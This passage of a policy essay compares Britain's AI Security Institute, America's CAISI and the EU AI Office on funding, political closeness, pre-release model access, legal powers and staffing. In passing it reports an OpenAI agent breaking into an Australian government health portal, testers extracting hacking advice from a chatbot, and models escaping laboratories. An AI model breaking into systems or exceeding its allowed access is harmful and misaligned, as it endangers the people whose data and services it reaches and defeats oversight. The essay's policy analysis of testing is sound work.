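The £66 million is converted at the exchange rate implied by the newspaper's figures. At that rate, AISI has nearly nine times CAISI's regular allocation, close to the "one-eighth" that Associated Press gives. The loan comes from a federal fund for modernising government technology, and adding half of it to CAISI's allocation reduces the ratio to Transformer's "almost six times". The £360 million would fund AISI for more than five years at its current rate, so it is probably a total for several years and is not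 comparable with one year of American funding. Transformer also puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

Closeness to the White House might not do much about this gap, because Congress votes on the regular budget and a President can give an office more work far more easily than he can fund it. In June some members of the House science committee wanted to authorise more than $20 million a year for CAISI, but a House rule held them to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The agencies that Trump chose to lead the June work did not get new money either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relied on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse on software flaws it was supposed to run. The White House also proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million.

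### AISI and the Prime Minister

AISI was influential before it had a formal place near the Prime Minister. Rishi Sunak created it after a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when Andy Burnham moved it into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

In May, two months before the move, The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its testers had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They tell the developer about such weaknesses, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back. In April, AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. The institute did all this while it was part of an ordinary department,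 so the July move cannot explain its standing with companies.

AISI had personal links to the rest of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already advising Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs. Transformer mentions both links in explaining why AISI seemed to have more influence across government than CAISI. But advice to a prime minister is usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which of Starmer's decisions, if any, Leung changed.

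Some of AISI's influence is easier to see, such as the credit it received in the system cards (safety documents) for OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models. Transformer contrasted this with CAISI, which received none. That does not necessarily mean CAISI found no weaknesses, because companies decide what to include in system cards, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses confidentially or to other parts of government. It was also changing directors while the companies were writing the cards. Still, a developer has no obvious reason to credit a foreign institute for weaknesses it did not find.

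The NCSC relied on AISI's results when it advised British organisations in December, and Burnham read parts of the institute's letter to MPs. Officials paid attention to the institute in both cases, but this doesn't show that it changed their decisions. Haigh would probably have urged organisations to patch their systems quickly even without the Astra test, and Burnham had his own reasons for wanting AI safety on the G20 agenda.

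The institute has also stayed willing to publish alarming findings since the move. Within a few days, it warned the Prime Minister that AI might outrun human control and reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range. But Burnham wanted to act on AI safety, so his office welcomed those findings, and they do not prove that closeness has done AISI no harm. A harder test would be publishing a result that embarrassed a company whose investment ministers were trying to attract, or one that showed a government AI project to be unsafe.

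AISI is not fully open either. The New York Times reports that it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons to withhold some findings, such as a working method for extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot. But outsiders can't check whether AISI withholds only dangerous results or also some that are merely awkward.

### Differences between the two countries

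The two institutes became close to political leaders in different ways. In Britain, Leung, a senior member of AISI, took a second job advising the Prime Minister. In the United States, according to anonymous officials, White House staff gained a say in running CAISI. Leung could take test results to the Prime Minister, while Cairncross could tell the testers what to withhold. This may be why closeness seems to have helped AISI and hurt CAISI. Either arrangement could carry both information and instructions, though, and Starmer's or Burnham's office could have given Leung instructions that never became public.

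Money is an obvious alternative explanation. With several times CAISI's staff, AISI would probably find more vulnerabilities under any reporting line. It also had steadier leadership and faced less political conflict. CAISI had to test Anthropic's models while the administration was fighting with the company. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after it refused to drop contract terms limiting military use of its Claude models. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional.

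British leaders may also have less reason to control their testers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Washington has shown that it can cut off their foreign customers overnight. A CAISI finding could therefore justify or undermine a decision worth billions of dollars, and rival officials would want to see it first. No British minister could have taken Astra off the market, so AISI could call it dangerous without forcing anyone in London to act. If this is right, AISI is freer partly because the British government can't block models, and it might lose some of that freedom if Parliament granted that power.

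White House officials may have taken an interest in CAISI because Mythos had made its work more important, in which case Mythos increased both interference and influence. AISI's good relations with ministers may have begun with Sunak's enthusiasm for the subject, before its staff had proved themselves. Two cases are too few to establish what caused what, but they count against the idea that closeness automatically brings influence, since Commerce issued the export controls apparently without involving its own testing centre.

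### Finding decisions that a test changed

The clearest evidence of influence would be a decision that changed because of a test. To identify one, investigators would need to know what officials intended before they saw the result and what they did afterwards. GPT-5.6 is a promising case because the administration first delayed the model and then approved it. Dated papers could show whether officials approved it after evaluators found that the safeguards held, which would mean CAISI had real influence, or after a telephone call from an executive, which would mean it had little. The same kind of papers for Fable and Mythos would show whether anyone in Lutnick's office had read the test results before 12 June.

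It would also matter whether the result was convenient, since an official who already wants to restrict a company will readily cite a test that shows its model to be dangerous. A tester's influence is clearer when its finding made a minister give up something, such as an announced ban or a release that a friendly company wanted.

A congressional committee or an inspector general with access to classified papers could compare CAISI's drafts with the versions that left the centre to see whether officials tone down findings. Editing for secrecy should remove details that would help an attacker and leave the conclusions unchanged. If conclusions became milder after White House staff had read them, especially if this happened more often with companies that had friends in the administration, the critics would have proof. Khanna's questions to Lutnick were a start, but he asked for the administration's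 reasons, not its drafts.

Researchers could also compare AISI's work in the year before and the year after it moved in Britain's July 2026 reorganisation, because it kept its name and much of its staff. They could measure how long it took to publish each result, how many results it withheld, and how often it published something ministers would have preferred to keep quiet. AISI would have to give a parliamentary committee a confidential list of the withheld results, because they would not appear in its published reports. AI will also change over those two years, and a run of dangerous models could make the institute publish more or less for reasons unrelated to the Prime Minister.

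## Whether legal powers bring better access and better staff

Any comparison of AISI's work before and after July 2026 would have to account for the White House's reported request in September that American companies withhold their newest models from the institute. AISI had no legal right to demand access. Supporters of regulatory duties can cite this as a reason to give testers that right. Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that AISI had seen most of the leading models early without it. The two sides also disagree about recruitment, because a body that can punish companies may attract different people from one that can only study them.

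### What an access agreement gives AISI

Under an access agreement, a company voluntarily lets a government body test its models, often before release. AISI can then find a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it. AISI may also get a version that the public never sees, as when it tested Astra with the cyber safeguards off. Someone who tests a model only after release usually has to get past the safeguards, and by then criminals can use the model too.

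*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public testers disagree about a model's safety. Disclosure of incidents matters because a model can pass a test in London and misbehave elsewhere. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, but Australian officials did not disclose the breach until late September.

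In 2024 an earlier committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not let AISI test models before release, despite agreeing to at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. The government promised in reply to give AISI a basis in statute, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary role (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). By August 2026 Britain had still not announced compulsory testing. In July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament that legislation might come eventually, but that AISI was already getting early access to recent core models (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

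### The interruption in September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations only, and AISI did not test it beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

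Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it.

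The official's reason has some merit, since a government might want to repair its own networks before anyone abroad can use a model that finds holes in them. But Transformer notes that AISI and CAISI have agreed to share research and testing. Keeping the model from the British testers therefore also deprived the Americans of a second opinion. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week promoting AISI as a leader in global AI standards. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

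The administration reversed the request within about three weeks of Politico's story, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October, summarised by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine). The published accounts do not explain why the administration reversed the request, and no British minister had the power to force it to.

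The companies do not seem to have fallen out with AISI. They received a request from the US government, which had already shown it could hurt them when its export controls shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days that summer. Under a binding British rule, a company could at least have told the White House that it had a legal duty to let AISI test its models.

Such a rule might not have been enough. The MPs point out that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms, which are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch it there later or not at all. If the White House issued an order instead of a request, an American company would have to break one country's law or the other's, and American officials have more ways to punish it than British officials do.

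The committee wants a new law and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release. AISI would keep supplying technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Keeping the two bodies separate might preserve companies' willingness to talk to AISI, but only if the law limits what AISI must pass on. A company that expects AISI to share what it says will be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. In October Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that Narayan's own plans included no new regulatory power or obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

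### What the EU's legal right has produced

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the right to demand a model for testing. This would probably not have given it access to Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and Anthropic had given this one only to American organisations. The Commission could demand Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, both launched on 22 September, once they were on sale in the EU. AISI had no power to demand either model at any point.

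The Act's disputed exemption for research and testing before release could narrow the right further. If the exemption is read broadly, the AI Office's right of access begins around the time AISI's early testing normally ends. Parts of the Act support a narrower reading. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the training threshold for systemic risk, which can happen long before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether an accidental escape from a laboratory counts as such a test.

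So far the only visible result of the Commission's powers is the companies' reported replies about escaped models, though AISI's agreements do not guarantee AISI even that information. The Commission has not announced any decision forcing a developer to open a model to its evaluators, so outsiders can learn little from four months of enforcement about whether a legal right leads to better tests. The right may already be having an effect that outsiders cannot see, because a developer who knows that the Commission can compel access may offer it in private talks.

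### Access through pressure and contracts

American officials have obtained early access without a statute that requires it. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process under Executive Order 14409 had no legal basis, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable but objects to the secrecy around them. Officials have long published the technical limits at which export rules apply, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. The same approach would let developers know in advance whether their models need a review, and would let outsiders notice when officials demanded a model below the limit.

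Private evaluators have less leverage than any government. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies either invite or pay outside testers, and control the terms in both cases. Developers have reportedly limited what testers learn about a model and given them very little time. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations in the evaluation business, so they have an interest in stronger rights for evaluators, but testers describe similar problems. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

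AISI does not need the companies' money, but it needs their models, so it probably feels some of the same pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" access, which is close to the access the Commission can order. Disputes over publishing the findings have already begun, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Testers would then have less to lose by annoying a developer, because the developer could not choose a friendlier tester next time.

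### Three teams and how they are paid

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but its unit for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models had 36 people when those powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is about the size AISI was in its first year.

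| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff | 36 |
| Power to demand a model | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Main pay routes | Civil service salary plus an allowance for technical skills | Federal pay scale, or the home employer's salary for people on loan | EU pay scales, with some staff on fixed-term contracts |
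| Signs of how long people stay | Geoffrey Irving since April 2024; Jade Leung more than two years as technology chief | Two directors left between April and July 2026 | Too new to judge |

The gap in staff numbers counts against the idea that legal powers attract staff by themselves. It does not show that they put recruits off, because AISI started earlier and has a large budget of its own, and the AI Office can also use its panel of 60 scientists and hire outside testers.

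All three compete with much richer employers. Michael Kratsios told a House committee that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered at most £145,000. Leading AI companies often pay far more, partly in shares. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them.

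Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit such people for "tours of duty", in which they would serve for a limited period and then return to their careers. A researcher may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for twenty. People who have recently built models also know current methods, which a permanent official may not. But a newcomer may spend months getting a security clearance and learning how government works. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so someone on a two-year tour might finish only two or three projects of that size.

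Borrowing staff from universities and non-profits solves part of the pay problem. American law normally allows these loans for two years, with an extension of up to two more, but does not let ordinary companies lend staff in the same way. The newer Tech Force programme also takes managers on leave from partner technology companies. These managers may expect to return to a firm with business before the government.

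Even staff loaned or hired from non-profits can have industry ties. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser from 2021 to 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later supported policies that Anthropic favoured. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. People worried about AI risk might have joined that non-profit because of their views, so the staff's support for these policies does not prove that the money influenced them. But an official reading their advice would have wanted to know about the connection.

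Short stays suit research better than enforcement. A scientist can publish a finding and leave, and colleagues can build on it. A case that leads to an EU fine can take years, and a court challenge may follow. By the time judges examine the decisive test, the person who designed it may have left to work for a competitor of the fined company. A regulator therefore needs some testers who stay, which makes the difference in pay harder to overcome.

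### American technologist teams after 2025

Legal powers have not protected technical staff from political leaders who want a smaller agency. The CFPB and CISA both had such powers, yet the CFPB's technologist programme has probably collapsed and CISA has lost about a third of its staff.

Teams that built software for the government also lost staff. In early 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house software consultancy that other agencies could hire. Around the same time, 21 employees resigned in protest from the former US Digital Service, which the new administration had made the home of the Department of Government Efficiency. These people built public services and did not regulate companies, but an engineer considering a move from industry to any federal job would have noticed what happened to them.

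CAISI survived without powers over companies, though officials took work and publicity away from it. Whether an agency keeps its experts seems to depend more on what its leaders want than on its legal powers. A statute such as Jay Obernolte's bill could still protect a centre without giving its testers power to punish anyone.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

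In the Commerce Department's gentler account, an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By this account, the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started and who made the decision, but none attributes the decision to a finding that he had broken an ethics rule.

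Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He had no obvious tie to a leading AI developer. He resigned in July after three months, and a department official then said the appointment had been interim from the outset (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In April, however, a department spokesman had introduced Fall as the "next Director" without calling the post temporary, at least in the statement Mitchell quotes. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director.

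There was a reasonable argument against Burns's appointment. In April the most urgent model for CAISI to assess was Anthropic's Mythos, and other developers might have doubted that he would treat their products the same way. But excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would rule out many of the people who know the models best. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and AISI's Irving also came from the industry.

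### Recusal, divestment and waiting periods

Governments have three main ways to manage conflicts of interest when they hire from industry. The recruit can stay out of decisions about a former employer (recusal) or sell their shares (divestment). They can also wait for a fixed period before handling the company's affairs or, after leaving government, before working for the company again.

US federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a specific matter that would directly affect their own finances, unless they have an exemption. Ethics rules also generally keep new recruits out of specific cases involving a former employer for a year, though the agency can make exceptions. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government in a specific case they personally handled. British rules can make senior officials wait up to two years before taking certain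 outside jobs.

Recusal rules work better in a large agency than in a small testing centre. A former Anthropic researcher at the FDA could stay out of every matter involving Anthropic with little effect on the agency's work. At CAISI, the same person could not test some of the most important models, including the ones they understood best. If they still held Anthropic shares, recusal would not fully remove the conflict, because a damaging finding about OpenAI could raise the value of those shares.

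Selling the shares would deal with that problem, but it can be expensive or impractical when a company is not listed on a stock exchange. It also doesn't remove the influence of friendships or the hope of returning to the company. A waiting period after government service addresses the hope of returning, but makes a short tour much less attractive to someone who has already taken a pay cut.

Britain had its own dispute over recusal in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah calls this a clear conflict of interest. She asked Narayan whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious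 for recusal to manage. ARIA does not test companies' models, but much of its research involves AI, so a chair who stepped aside from everything of interest to Anthropic might miss a good deal of ARIA's business.

A regulator has to apply conflict-of-interest rules more strictly than an institute that only publishes research. The developer can challenge the independence of outside experts whom the Commission appoints, and could cite a tester's old job as a reason to overturn an order. Legal powers therefore make access more secure but reduce the number of people who can safely use it. A partial solution is to let recent industry recruits design general methods while colleagues with no ties to the developer run the tests that support a legal case.

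### Figures that would settle it

For each major model released over the next year, AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could record how many days before release they received it, whether the safeguards could be turned off, what they asked for but did not get, and whether they could publish the result. If the AI Office got models as early and as fully as AISI, the case for legal powers would be much stronger. If AISI kept getting them earlier, the powers would look most useful for protecting against another interruption like September's. The records should also note any request from another government, so that a decision made in Washington is not mistaken for a company's reluctance.

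The useful figures on staffing are the share of job offers accepted, median tenure, and how many staff come from or leave for a company that the body tests. None of the three bodies appears to publish these. Counting the tests each person missed because of recusal would show how much expertise the bodies lose to conflict-of-interest rules. Britain could provide the best comparison if it created the regulator that the MPs want, because the new body and AISI would recruit in the same country, from the same companies, with different legal powers.
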